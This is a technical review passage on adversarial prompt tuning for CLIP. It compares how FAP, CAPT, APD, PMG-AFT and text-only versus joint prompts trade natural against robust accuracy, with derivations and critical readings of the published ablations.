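The extra factor in FAP's loss is odd at first sight. The usual aim of a robust encoder is to keep the attacked image's embedding close to the normal one, and there is a simple guarantee behind this. For embeddings of length 1, the similarity to any text can change by at most

$$\|\tilde z - z\| = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos(z, \tilde z)}$$

If the embeddings of a normal image and its attacked version have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, the attack can change the image's similarity to any text embedding by at most 0.014. If a cat picture's similarity to "cat" exceeds its similarity to "dog" by 0.03, such an attack can't make CLIP classify it as "dog". FARE, the unsupervised method in *Robust CLIP*, uses this idea by training the encoder to keep the embeddings of attacked images near the original CLIP's embeddings of the normal images.

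Closeness is sufficient for robustness but not necessary, because CLIP's predictions depend only on the differences between an image's similarities to the class texts. An attack can therefore move the embedding in some directions without changing any prediction. In the 512-dimensional space of ViT-B/32, ten class embeddings leave at least 503 such directions. Adding classes can reduce this number, and ImageNet's thousand classes can leave none. So in theory, FAP's two aims are compatible on most of the datasets.

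Zhou and colleagues give a practical reason for the separation. They plotted embeddings of Caltech101 images from a single class and found that, after training without the factor, some attacked embeddings lay very close to normal ones. With the factor, the two groups were clearly separate. They interpret the closeness as a shortcut in which training lowers the loss by making the perturbations minimal, so the prompt learns little from them. They also argue that forcing an image encoder to give the same output for normal and attacked images somewhat reduces its ability to generalise, and that CLIP can avoid this by requiring agreement only after the comparison with text.

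The plot doesn't establish that there was a shortcut. An attacked embedding can be close to the normal one because the two-step training attack was too weak, or because the prompt has made the encoder robust. Only the first is a problem, and a stronger attack at test time would reveal it. Training without the factor still gave 37.70% robust accuracy under PGD-100, compared with 39.15% for FAP, so it did make the model more resistant to attacks.

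The 1.45-point gain is also within ordinary variation. In the main experiments, FAP's robust accuracy on base classes has a standard deviation of 2.15 points, averaged over the datasets. Its three-seed average is 38.05%, which is 1.1 points below the figure in the ablation.

A larger effective weight could also explain the base-class gain. The factor is greater than 1 for any cosine above zero, so FAP at $\lambda = 1.5$ penalises disagreement more heavily than plain KL at the same $\lambda$. The sweep allows a rough correction. Plain KL's natural accuracy of 71.20% lies between FAP's results at $\lambda = 1.0$ and $\lambda = 1.5$. Linear interpolation between those results gives FAP a robust accuracy of 37.9% at that point, close to plain KL's 37.7%. Plain KL with a slightly larger $\lambda$ would therefore probably match FAP on base classes. On new classes, the same correction leaves FAP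 ahead by about 2.6 points of natural accuracy and 1.9 points of robust accuracy. This is the best evidence for the factor, though it comes from single averages with no measure of spread.

The other two ways of separating the embeddings, MSE and MAE, reduced robust accuracy on base classes to 20.34% and 30.56% respectively, while natural accuracy rose in both cases. If these measures multiply the KL term as the cosine does, they may have made it so small that training mostly ignored the attacked images. The cosine factor carries a milder form of this risk, because moving the embeddings apart lowers the loss even when the predictions still disagree, as in the last two rows of the worked example. If the embeddings pointed in opposite directions, the penalty would vanish. A fair test would compare FAP with plain KL over a range of $\lambda$, using several seeds.

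### Choosing the training attack

Each training step includes an attack that increases a chosen loss. TeCoA uses the cross-entropy with the true label for both the attack and the training. FAP's training attack instead increases the KL divergence between the normal and attacked predictions, but its tests use cross-entropy attacks on both FAP and the other methods.

A KL attack can't start from the normal image itself. The two predictions are identical there, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore start TRADES's attack from the image plus a small amount of random noise. For small perturbations the divergence is approximately

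$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\right) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F \delta$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the prediction is to each combination of pixel changes. The gradient is $F\delta$, so the first step amplifies whichever parts of the noise affect the prediction most. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel value by a full step, however small the gradient is.

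The KL attack also behaves differently when CLIP misclassifies the normal image. Suppose the first class is correct and the prediction for the normal image is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). Moving probability from the second class to the first increases the divergence, so the attack may produce an image that CLIP classifies correctly. The consistency term would then pull the prediction back towards the wrong class. An attack that uses the true label doesn't have this problem, and Zhou and colleagues note that FAP could also use such an attack.

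Their published comparison instead tests whether the training attack should include the cosine factor. Including it barely changed robust accuracy, which was 38.05% without the factor and 38.06% with it on base classes, and 21.86% without it and 22.03% with it on new classes. They left the factor out for simplicity.

### Losses for robust encoders

The case for the two-term loss is different when the encoder is already robust, because TeCoA then starts with far fewer wrong predictions to correct. Yang and colleagues compared the losses on StanfordCars with such an encoder. TeCoA, which uses cross-entropy on attacked images, gave 44.35% natural and 36.70% robust accuracy, while natural cross-entropy with a KL penalty gave 73.88% and 33.24%. TeCoA's robust accuracy was therefore about 3.5 points higher, but its natural accuracy was almost 30 points lower. Their full method also uses predictions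 from a frozen CLIP.

ADAPT, the 2026 method from Chen and colleagues, still uses cross-entropy on attacked images, with a robust encoder, and adds two terms that act on the text embeddings. One keeps them near the embeddings of hand-written prompts. The other keeps their average at right angles to that of a "decoy" prompt, which the method trains to pick up shortcuts. A shortcut here means that the prompt learns to recognise the perturbation patterns that the attack produces on the training classes, which is different from what Zhou and colleagues mean by the term. In tests at 4/255, the joint version of ADAPT had 56.82% natural and 28.52% robust accuracy on base classes, and FAP had 58.00% and 27.96%. With a robust encoder, a loss built on attacked labels can therefore perform about as well as FAP's on the classes it was trained on.

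## Using a clean model as a guide

The losses described so far compare CLIP's prediction for an attacked image with the true label or with CLIP's own prediction for the normal image. A loss can also compare the attacked-image prediction with that of a second model, called a guide or teacher, which doesn't have to be robust. CAPT (consistency-guided adversarial prompt tuning), the joint-prompt method from Yang and colleagues, uses a frozen CLIP as the guide. Adversarial prompt distillation trains the guide alongside the robust model. PMG-AFT uses the original CLIP to guide the training of visual prompts.

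### A target that training can't move

A model's own prediction is a weak target because training can change it. Training can make CLIP less confident on normal images, or it can cause the collapse described earlier, in which every class gets the same probability.

A frozen guide avoids both problems, since training can lower the penalty only by changing the prediction for the attacked image. Suppose the guide predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for a normal image, and a collapsed prompt gives each of the three classes a probability of 1/3. The collapsed model agrees perfectly with itself, but its divergence from the guide is

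$$\tfrac{1}{3}\ln\frac{1/3}{0.7} + \tfrac{1}{3}\ln\frac{1/3}{0.2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\ln\frac{1/3}{0.1} \approx 0.324$$

CAPT gives consistency a weight of 100, so this would add 32 to the loss, compared with a natural cross-entropy of 1.1.

The drawback of a frozen guide is that it never gets better at the task. If it misclassifies the normal image, the penalty pulls the prediction for the attacked image towards the same mistake.

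### CAPT's two targets and the weight between them

CAPT uses both kinds of target. Write $p$ and $\tilde p$ for the tuned model's predictions for the normal and attacked images, and $q$ for the frozen CLIP's prediction for the normal image. The loss is

$$L_{\text{CAPT}} = -\log p_y + \lambda\left[(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,p) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

The first KL term is the consistency loss from the previous section, and the second compares the attacked prediction with the guide's. The weight $\alpha$ sets the guide's share:

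$$\alpha = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{CE}(q, y))}{\exp(\mathrm{CE}(q, y)) + \exp(\mathrm{CE}(p, y))}$$

where CE is the cross-entropy with the true label. Yang and colleagues describe this as weighting the two terms by how reliable the models' predictions are on normal images, so one would expect the more reliable model to get more weight.

The printed formula does the opposite. For a single image, the exponential of the cross-entropy is one divided by the probability given to the true class, so the weight simplifies to

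$$\alpha = \frac{1/q_y}{1/q_y + 1/p_y} = \frac{p_y}{p_y + q_y}$$

The guide's weight therefore rises with the tuned model's confidence in the right answer and falls with the guide's own.

Suppose the first class is correct, and the tuned model predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) while the frozen CLIP predicts (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Their cross-entropies are 0.357 and 1.609, with exponentials 1.43 and 5. This gives $\alpha = 5/6.43 \approx 0.78$, so the frozen CLIP gets 78% of the weight even though it misclassifies the image.

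This can change which class the loss favours. With $p$ and $q$ fixed, the weighted sum of the two divergences is smallest when $\tilde p$ is proportional to $p^{1-\alpha} q^{\alpha}$. In the example, this gives a $\tilde p$ of (0.29, 0.45, 0.26), so the wrong class is most likely. Swapping the weights gives (0.59, 0.27, 0.14), so the right class is most likely.

A minus sign in front of each cross-entropy would swap the weights, so the formula may contain a misprint, although the algorithm in the supplement repeats the same formula. The printed version could also be useful. As the prompts fit the training images, $p_y$ approaches 1 and the guide's weight grows, which strengthens the pull towards the frozen CLIP when overfitting becomes more likely. Yang and colleagues don't compare the adaptive weight with a fixed one, so it's unclear whether adapting it helps.

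### How much the frozen guide adds

Yang and colleagues tested the parts of the loss on StanfordCars with 16 images per class. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of correct answers that the attack makes wrong.

| Loss | Natural accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Overturned (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy on attacked images | 44.35 | 36.70 | 17 |
| Cross-entropy on normal images | 74.97 | 8.47 | 89 |
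| Normal + own consistency | 73.88 | 33.24 | 55 |
| Normal + frozen guide | 75.69 | 29.44 | 61 |
| Full CAPT loss | 76.07 | 35.65 | 53 |

Compared with plain adversarial training in the first row, the full loss raises natural accuracy by almost 32 points and lowers robust accuracy by one point. That is a very good trade-off for someone who needs both kinds of accuracy, but the full loss gives no more robustness than training on attacked labels.

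The natural cross-entropy alone already gives a natural accuracy of 74.97%, so most of the recovery in natural accuracy doesn't come from the guide. Adding the guide to the natural cross-entropy and the model's own consistency term raises natural accuracy by 2.2 points and robust accuracy by 2.4. Yang and colleagues don't report how much the results vary over repeated runs, so part of these small gains could be due to chance.

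When each target is used alone, the frozen guide gives 1.8 points more natural accuracy than own consistency, as expected from a target that doesn't pull on the normal prediction. But it gives 3.8 points less robust accuracy, perhaps because a frozen CLIP is much worse at identifying car models than the tuned one. How much worse depends on the guide's image encoder. Yang and colleagues start from a robust encoder, but don't make clear whether the "pre-trained frozen CLIP" uses it too. With hand-written text, the robust encoder correctly classifies 25.31% of normal StanfordCars images in its 1/255 version and 10.33% in its 4/255 version. The standard encoder got 60.40% in the tests by Zhou and colleagues.

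The ablation's perturbation budget is also unstated, and its last row matches neither of CAPT's main results on this dataset, which are 77.02% natural and 51.37% robust accuracy at 1/255, and 74.59% and 26.17% at 4/255. The row's two figures fall between these results, which is consistent with a budget of 2/255. The ablation's rows are probably comparable with one another, but comparing the first row with CAPT's main results could be misleading about whether the full loss improves robustness.

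In other tests of CAPT, the guide raised robust accuracy by about two to three points over own consistency, and natural accuracy by less than one. On ImageNet at 4/255, with 16 images per class, robust accuracy rose from 18.45% to 21.73% and natural accuracy from 60.53% to 60.98%. When Yang and colleagues trained prompts on 100 images per ImageNet class and tested them on ten other datasets, the guide raised average robust accuracy from 17.5% to 19.7% and natural accuracy from 48.0% to 48.7%.

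### Training the guide at the same time

Adversarial prompt distillation (APD), which Xin Wang and co-authors presented at the ICASSP conference in 2026, replaces the frozen guide with one that learns the task. It uses two copies of CLIP, a teacher and a student, and gives each its own joint prompts. The teacher sees normal images, the student sees attacked ones, and both sets of prompts train at once. The usual distillation loss for such a pair is

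$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p^{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,p^{\text{student}}(x+\delta)\right)$$

The teacher doesn't need to be robust, because the attacker never changes its input during training. Its prompts can therefore specialise in normal images, whereas the student's few trained values must also handle attacked images. Only the student is needed after training, so the teacher adds no computation when classifying an image.

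CAPT's two consistency terms can be seen as the extreme cases of this design. One uses a frozen teacher. The other uses a teacher that shares all its prompts with the student, so it learns the task but also changes whenever the student adapts to the attack. APD's teacher can learn the task without sharing the student's prompts. On StanfordCars, such a teacher could be considerably more accurate than a frozen CLIP, since CAPT's prompts reached 74.97% when trained only on normal images.

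Training both at once also means that the student starts with poor targets that keep changing, because the teacher is at first little better at the task than a frozen CLIP. Training the teacher first would give the student better targets but add a training stage. A finished teacher's predictions could also be so confident that a student with few trained parameters can't match them under attack, whereas a teacher that is still training provides easier targets at first.

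The extra computation per step should be modest. The teacher needs one forward and one backward pass on normal images, while a student trained against a three-step attack needs about four of each. CAPT's frozen guide can require even less computation because its predictions for normal images never change. Unless training uses random crops or other augmentation, CAPT can compute these predictions once and store them.

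### Original CLIP as a guide for visual prompts

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, introduced PMG-AFT mainly for tuning the image encoder's weights, but they also applied it to visual prompts. Its loss has three terms, which they weight equally:

$$L = -\log \tilde p_y + \mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\tilde q) + \mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,p)$$

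The first term is the TeCoA loss, and the last measures the tuned model's own consistency. The middle term compares the tuned model with the original CLIP, whose prediction is $\tilde q$. Unlike the guides in CAPT and APD, the original CLIP takes the attacked image as input here.

That choice is risky because the original CLIP is easy to fool. The attack targets the tuned model, so the perturbation may work less well on the original. But a prompted CLIP has the same weights as the original, and early in training the same perturbation may well fool both. The penalty would then push the tuned model toward the guide's wrong prediction.

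For the visual prompts, Wang and colleagues trained a pixel pattern the size of the whole image together with 100 prompt tokens. They trained on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and tested on 16 datasets, including TinyImageNet. In a second set of experiments, reported in the supplement to *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, they trained on CIFAR100. The table gives averages over the 16 datasets, with robust accuracy measured under ten steps of PGD at 1/255.

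| Method (standard ViT-B/32) | TinyImageNet: natural (%) | TinyImageNet: robust (%) | CIFAR100: natural (%) | CIFAR100: robust (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 59.98 | 17.38 | 59.98 | 17.75 |
| Visual prompt, TeCoA | 28.50 | 18.27 | 35.36 | 15.81 |
| Visual prompt, PMG-AFT | 36.03 | 22.74 | 42.42 | 18.71 |
| Weight tuning, TeCoA | 46.99 | 26.96 | 55.95 | 21.35 |
| Weight tuning, PMG-AFT | 55.71 | 31.95 | 56.68 | 26.06 |

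With tuning on TinyImageNet, PMG-AFT raises the visual prompt's average natural accuracy by 7.5 points and its average robust accuracy by 4.5 points. Robust accuracy rises on 15 of the 16 datasets, including TinyImageNet, and falls on DTD. With tuning on CIFAR100, the average gains are 7.1 points in natural accuracy and 2.9 points in robust accuracy.

The TeCoA prompts are a weak baseline, though. When trained on TinyImageNet, they lost more than half of CLIP's natural accuracy and gained less than one point of robustness. When trained on CIFAR100, they were less robust than CLIP with no defence. Even the PMG-AFT prompt trained on CIFAR100 gained only one point of robustness over undefended CLIP and lost almost 18 points of natural accuracy. The large visual prompt that Mao and colleagues trained with TeCoA on the full ImageNet had a natural accuracy of 53.00%, on a slightly different group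 of datasets. More varied training images may therefore help a visual prompt more than a guide does.

The original CLIP also may not account for most of the gain in robustness, since PMG-AFT adds own consistency too. Wang and colleagues measured the two effects separately only for weight tuning on TinyImageNet. Adding the guide to TeCoA raised average natural accuracy by 11.3 points and robust accuracy by 1.5. Then adding own consistency raised robust accuracy by another 3.5 points but lowered natural accuracy by 2.6. If visual prompts behave in the same way, the guide mostly restores natural accuracy, and own consistency provides most of the gain in robustness.

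The same ablation supports the worry about giving the guide attacked images. On TinyImageNet, the training dataset, adding the guide cut robust accuracy from 19.33% to 6.64%, and adding own consistency raised it only to 14.84%. Wang and colleagues attribute lower robustness on the training dataset to reduced overfitting, which could explain a small drop. A fall of two-thirds suggests that the guide also trained the model towards wrong answers. Replacing $\tilde q$ with the guide's prediction for the normal image, as in CAPT, would test this.

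Wang and colleagues also varied what the guide term compares, again with weight tuning. Comparing predictions by KL divergence gave 31.95% robust accuracy, while comparing image embeddings gave 24.53% with a cosine distance and 22.90% with a squared distance. Both embedding versions were less robust than TeCoA without a guide. Matching embeddings may be too strict a requirement, for the reason given earlier for FAP's cosine factor.

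The supplement justifies KL theoretically by claiming that minimising it maximises the mutual information between the two models. The derivation fails because it uses the formula for a joint entropy in place of a cross-entropy. The experiments therefore give better support for comparing predictions.

Guided prompts also lose much of their advantage in training time. An epoch on TinyImageNet took 661 seconds for the guided PMG-AFT prompt, compared with 364 for the TeCoA prompt, because the original CLIP has to process newly attacked images at every step. Tuning the weights with TeCoA took 551 seconds and gave better natural and robust accuracy than the guided prompt. The prompt still takes much less storage, which could matter to someone who needs a separate version of CLIP for each of many tasks.

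The robust averages under PGD are probably too high for all of these methods. Undefended CLIP scored 17.38% under PGD but 1.74% under AutoAttack. Among the weight-tuning methods, TeCoA scored 10.33% under AutoAttack and PMG-AFT scored 17.91%, so PMG-AFT's lead grew from 5.0 points under PGD to 7.6. Wang and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack on the visual prompts, so the prompts' 4.5-point gain was measured only under PGD, the weaker attack.

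## Does prompting both sides beat text-only prompts?

Joint prompts make CLIP far more robust to attacks than text-only prompts do when the encoder is standard, mostly because of the image prompts. With a robust encoder, whether joint prompts do better depends on the perturbation budget and the amount of training data.

### Why the image side should matter

The following argument is a simple derivation and not a published result. Write $z$ for an image's embedding, scaled to length 1, and $w_y$ and $w_c$ for the text vectors of the correct class and some other class. CLIP prefers the correct class as long as the margin $z \cdot (w_y - w_c)$ is positive. A small perturbation $\delta$ moves the embedding by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ holds the sensitivity of each embedding coordinate to each pixel value. The attacker can choose the sign of every pixel change, so to first order the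 correct class stays ahead only if

$$z \cdot (w_y - w_c) > \epsilon\,\|J^{\top}(w_y - w_c)\|_1$$

The right-hand side is the largest amount by which the attack can reduce the margin. Text prompts change only the $w$ vectors, while image-side prompts change $z$ and $J$.

Suppose the embedding has two coordinates, one for texture and one for shape, and a cat picture is at (0.6, 0.2). Let $u = w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}}$. Only the direction of $u$ matters, because doubling its length doubles both sides of the inequality. Texture and shape depend on different pixels, so the attacker can shift both at once, texture by up to 0.8 and shape by up to 0.3. An image prompt reduces the maximum shift in shape to 0.1.

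| Encoder | $u = (1, 0)$, texture only | $u = (0, 1)$, shape only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without image prompt | margin 0.6, attack 0.8: fails | margin 0.2, attack 0.3: fails |
| With image prompt | margin 0.6, attack 0.8: fails | margin 0.2, attack 0.1: holds |

Without the image prompt, no text direction protects the picture, because the margin is at most $0.6|u_1| + 0.2|u_2|$ and the attack can remove $0.8|u_1| + 0.3|u_2|$, which is always more. If the hand-written text relies on texture, the image prompt alone doesn't protect the picture either, but the two prompts together do.

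With different numbers, a text prompt can be enough. It would be here if the attacker could shift shape by only 0.1 from the start. It is also enough in the toy problem that Chen and colleagues use to explain ADAPT, where one feature carries over to new classes and the other doesn't, and turning the text vector towards the first keeps the classifier robust. An image prompt can also reduce robustness by increasing $J$ or shrinking the margin.

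Measurements of attacked embeddings fit the argument. *NAP-Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports how far an attack moves CLIP's image features on average. The distance was 8.67 without a trained prompt and 8.63 with a text prompt, which can change the result slightly because the attacker aims at different text vectors. It fell to 4.87 with image prompts, 4.76 with independent joint prompts and 3.58 with FAP, even though FAP's loss rewards moving the clean and attacked embeddings apart. These distances exceed 2, the maximum between two vectors of length 1, so the features were not scaled to length 1, and part of the drop could come from prompts that make all embeddings shorter.

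### Few-shot results with a standard encoder

Zhou and colleagues tested all the designs on the standard ViT-B/32. The table shows results averaged over 11 datasets, with PGD-100 at 1/255 as the attack. Without a trained prompt, CLIP has 61.91% natural accuracy and 4.26% robust accuracy.

| Method | Side | Natural, 16 shots (%) | Robust, 1 shot (%) | Robust, 4 shots (%) | Robust, 16 shots (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
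| AdvTP | text | 60.73 | 3.75 | 4.55 | 6.42 |
| AdvVP | image | 33.59 | 14.04 | 13.08 | 14.28 |
| AdvVLP | both | 58.62 | 9.01 | 18.80 | 30.84 |
| AdvMaPLe | both | 64.24 | 8.58 | 18.07 | 32.98 |
| FAP | both | 65.32 | 7.88 | 19.59 | 34.61 |

At 16 shots, text prompts add only two points of robust accuracy to CLIP, while joint prompts add 27 to 30. Every joint method beats the text-only method, AdvTP, on every dataset. AdvTP and the joint method AdvVLP use the same loss, so the 24-point gap between them can't be due to FAP's better loss.

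AdvTP trains only on attacked images, yet it keeps almost all of CLIP's natural accuracy and raises it on some datasets, for example from 66.9% to 86.6% on Flowers102. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the text prompt's ability to capture semantic information. A simpler explanation is that a text prompt can't damage the image embeddings because it doesn't change them.

AdvVP's average is hard to interpret because its training sometimes collapsed. On the four datasets where it trained reliably at 16 shots (ImageNet, Caltech101, Flowers102 and SUN397), mean robust accuracy is 11.2% for AdvTP, 26.3% for AdvVP and 44.6% for AdvVLP. So when a mostly pixel-based image prompt trains properly, it already does much better than a text prompt.

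At one shot the order changes, and AdvVP is the most robust method. Its lead over AdvVLP comes from four datasets (Flowers102, OxfordPets, EuroSAT and DTD), and AdvVLP is ahead on average across the others. On EuroSAT, AdvVP's natural accuracy is 9.87% and its robust accuracy is 9.80%, about what a classifier would get by always predicting the same one of the ten classes. The joint methods' robust accuracy is between 0% and 0.6%, so AdvVP leads on this dataset only because an attacker can't change a constant prediction. AdvVP has a real lead on Flowers102, where its robust accuracy is 29.7% and the joint methods reach at most 6.6%.

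All the joint methods beat AdvVP on ImageNet, SUN397 and StanfordCars, even at one shot. These datasets have the most classes, so one image per class gives the prompts at least 196 images to learn from. Zhou and colleagues also used ten epochs at every training size, so training on fewer images meant fewer updates. Deep prompts may disturb the encoder at first and need a certain number of updates to recover. Longer training at one shot would test this.

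### CAPT and text-only APT on a robust encoder

Yang and colleagues compared CAPT, their joint method, with the text-only APT on robust ViT-B/32 encoders. The APT version in the table shares one set of vectors across all classes. The table also includes partial adversarial fine-tuning (PAFT), which discards the text encoder and trains a new linear layer on the frozen image encoder. All methods use 16 images per class and are tested against PGD-100.

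| Budget | Method | ImageNet natural (%) | ImageNet robust (%) | Natural, 11 datasets (%) | Robust, 11 datasets (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/255 | Hand-written text | 55.16 | 38.49 | 45.2 | 32.1 |
| 1/255 | APT | 58.02 | 40.83 | 66.5 | 49.0 |
| 1/255 | PAFT | 52.42 | 39.12 | 66.4 | 51.0 |
| 1/255 | CAPT | 64.34 | 38.93 | 72.9 | 52.7 |
| 4/255 | Hand-written text | 39.63 | 10.28 | 33.0 | 10.3 |
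| 4/255 | APT | 40.78 | 12.17 | 51.1 | 20.2 |
| 4/255 | PAFT | 31.92 | 12.90 | 51.5 | 22.9 |
| 4/255 | CAPT | 60.98 | 21.73 | 69.1 | 38.2 |

At 4/255, CAPT leads APT on ImageNet by 20 points of natural accuracy and almost 10 points of robust accuracy. At 1/255, its natural accuracy is higher than APT's but its robust accuracy is 1.9 points lower, and it barely improves on hand-written text prompts.

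On ImageNet, 70% of correct answers survive an attack of size 1/255 with hand-written text, 70% with APT and 61% with CAPT. The encoder already resisted attacks of this size, and CAPT reduced that resistance somewhat in exchange for natural accuracy. At 4/255 the shares are 26%, 30% and 36%, so CAPT both produced more correct answers and kept a larger share of them under attack.

Results on other datasets at 1/255 are also mixed. CAPT is less robust than APT on Caltech101 (by 1 point) and OxfordPets (by 4), but more robust on Food101 (by 5), FGVCAircraft (by 12) and StanfordCars (by 14). On those last three, CAPT also has much higher natural accuracy (77.02% against APT's 60.23% on StanfordCars). Its average lead of 3.7 points at this budget therefore depends on fine-grained datasets that the robust encoder already classified badly.

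More training data helps the joint prompts more than the text prompts. This is CAPT's average robust accuracy minus APT's, in percentage points:

| Budget | 1 shot | 4 shots | 16 shots | All training images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/255 | −2.5 | +1.9 | +3.7 | +5.8 |
| 4/255 | +7.4 | +12.2 | +18.0 | +20.4 |

("All" means 100 images per class for ImageNet.) With one image per class and a robust encoder, text prompts are the better choice for robustness at 1/255. On ImageNet, CAPT's robust accuracy in this setting is 29.87%, almost nine points below that of hand-written text.

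At 4/255 on ImageNet, with 16 images per class, CAPT recovers nearly all the natural accuracy that the encoder lost in adversarial training and doubles its robust accuracy. Gains that large on both measures are unusual, and Yang and colleagues attacked only with PGD, so the results need to be tested against stronger attacks.

### Separating the other differences

The text-only and joint prompts in these comparisons differ in more than the side they act on.

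| | AdvTP and AdvVLP | APT and CAPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encoder | standard | robust |
| Text-only prompt | 16 vectors at the input | vectors at the input |
| Joint prompt | 2 vectors per side at each of 9 layers | 16 vectors per side at each of 9 layers |
| Trained values, joint prompt | 23,040 | 184,320 |
| Epochs | 200 for text, 10 for joint | the same |
| Loss | the same | different |

Training length can't explain why AdvTP is less robust than AdvVLP, since the text prompt trained for 20 times as many epochs.

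The number of trained values is also a poor explanation. Yang and colleagues tested a version of APT with separate vectors for each class. With 16 vectors per class, it trains about 8.2 million values on ImageNet, or 44 times as many as CAPT. At 4/255 and 16 shots, its robust accuracy on ImageNet was 8.46%, below that of hand-written text. Over the 11 datasets, it averaged 20.7%, almost the same as with shared vectors.

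Depth is harder to rule out as an explanation, because both text-only baselines are shallow and both joint prompts are deep. In the depth experiment described earlier, apparently run on Flowers102, robust accuracy was 19.0% with joint prompts in two layers and three times as high with prompts in 12. AdvTP had 9.0% robust accuracy on Flowers102. Joint prompts therefore seem to have some advantage even when they are nearly as shallow as AdvTP, but depth accounts for most of the gap at 12 layers.

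Deeper text prompts probably wouldn't close that gap, and PAFT helps to show why. Its linear layer can set the class vectors to any values at all, including any that a deep text prompt could produce. If better class vectors were enough, PAFT should do well given plenty of data. With all the training images, the robust averages are:

| Method | What it can change | 1/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
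| APT, shared vectors | class vectors | 54.3 | 24.8 |
| APT, separate vectors | class vectors | 57.1 | 27.0 |
| PAFT | class vectors | 56.9 | 27.5 |
| CAPT | class vectors and image embeddings | 60.1 | 45.2 |

The three methods that change only the class vectors score within three points of one another at each budget, although they train very different numbers of parameters. CAPT is 3 points above the best of them at 1/255 and almost 18 points above at 4/255. The first-order argument implies that this gap should widen, because a larger budget multiplies the effect of $J$. The pattern also fits the earlier finding by Li, Guan and colleagues that retraining the final layer did little for a standard encoder.

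CAPT's loss may still explain its lead, since it also learns from normal images and a frozen CLIP. Training CAPT's joint prompts with APT's loss would test this. The StanfordCars ablation described earlier did so and reached 44.35% natural and 36.70% robust accuracy, but it doesn't state the perturbation budget, which is needed to tell whether joint prompts beat text prompts on this dataset. APT's natural and robust accuracy on StanfordCars are 60.23% and 36.87% at 1/255, and 32.98% and 7.82% at 4/255. If the ablation used 1/255, joint prompts with APT's loss are no more robust than text prompts and much less accurate on natural images. If it used 4/255, their robust accuracy is almost five times as high.

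### Ablations that change only the side

Two papers train text-only, image-only and joint prompts on standard encoders under a common set-up. In *Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the three types of prompt using both ordinary adversarial prompt tuning and their distillation method, APD. They used 16 images per class, 16 vectors per prompted layer and 50 epochs throughout. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison as a baseline for NAP-Tuning. All figures are averages over 11 datasets at 1/255, and the joint prompts from *NAP-Tuning* are the independent version.

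| Experiment | Attack | Text only (%) | Image only (%) | Both (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luo and colleagues, ViT-B/16, ordinary tuning | PGD-100 | 3.9 | 39.7 | 43.8 |
| Luo and colleagues, ViT-B/16, distillation | PGD-100 | 4.1 | 42.3 | 48.4 |
| Luo and colleagues, ViT-L/14, ordinary tuning | PGD-100 | 38.0 | 48.5 | 69.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | PGD-100 | 4.4 | 21.0 | 20.5 |
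| Zhang and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | AutoAttack | 0.1 | 16.4 | 16.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, ViT-B/32 | PGD-100 | 6.3 | 20.7 | 20.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, ViT-B/32 | AutoAttack | 0.1 | 10.4 | 9.9 |

Image-only prompts beat text-only prompts in every row. In Luo and colleagues' results for ViT-B/16 with ordinary tuning, image-only prompts close 90% of the gap between text-only and joint prompts. Distillation barely helps text-only prompts, so a better loss doesn't make up for leaving the image encoder unprompted. More data doesn't make up for it either, since text-only prompts hardly improved when Luo and colleagues raised the number of images per class from 4 to 64, while the other designs became more robust.

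The text-only baselines in both papers are still shallow, so the cleanest comparison is between deep image prompts and deep joint prompts. The two papers disagree on this comparison. Luo and colleagues found that adding text prompts to image prompts raised average robust accuracy by 4.1 points with ordinary tuning and 6.1 with distillation. They don't report variation across repeated runs, but the joint prompts were ahead on all 11 datasets under both methods, which would be very unlikely if the text prompts added nothing. The gain varied by dataset. With ordinary tuning, it was 12.3 points on StanfordCars, 7.8 on UCF101 and only 0.5 on ImageNet.

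Zhang and colleagues found that adding text prompts made almost no difference, probably because their joint prompts didn't train well. On Flowers102 with ViT-B/32, the independent joint prompts had 54.3% natural accuracy, below the 66.6% of CLIP without a trained prompt. Their text-only prompt reached 91.3% on the same dataset, and AdvVLP reached 87.7% in experiments by Zhou and colleagues. The text side of the joint prompts had evidently not learned to distinguish the flowers, so it could add little. Zhang and colleagues trained against a five-step attack, and they report that earlier joint methods have trouble converging when the training attack is strong.

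Their text-only prompts may also have trained on weaker attacks than the other designs. Training took 34 minutes on OxfordPets, compared with 91 for image-only prompts, which suggests that it used the stored attacks of the original AdvPT. This is unlikely to matter much, since text-only prompts that trained on fresh attacks also did badly in the other two studies.

NAP-Tuning adds small correction networks to the encoders, and an ablation of these networks gives a clearer result. The image-side networks provided most of the robustness, the text-side networks helped somewhat, and using both worked best on every dataset. The prompts presumably stayed on both sides throughout, so the ablation doesn't test where prompts help, only where the correction networks do.

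The ViT-L/14 row is an outlier. Text-only prompts scored 38.0% with this encoder, about ten times their score with ViT-B/16, and joint prompts scored 69.2%. Luo and colleagues describe ViT-L/14 as the more robust encoder, but PGD may also have failed to find good perturbations. Joint prompts on ViT-L/14 scored 69.2% under PGD with full access to the model and 72.7% under a transfer attack without that access. With ViT-B/16, the figures were 43.8% and 59.6%. When full access helps an attacker so little, researchers usually suspect that the gradients have become uninformative. Testing with AutoAttack could settle this, but Luo and colleagues ran it only on ViT-B/16, where text-only prompts had almost no robustness left on many datasets.

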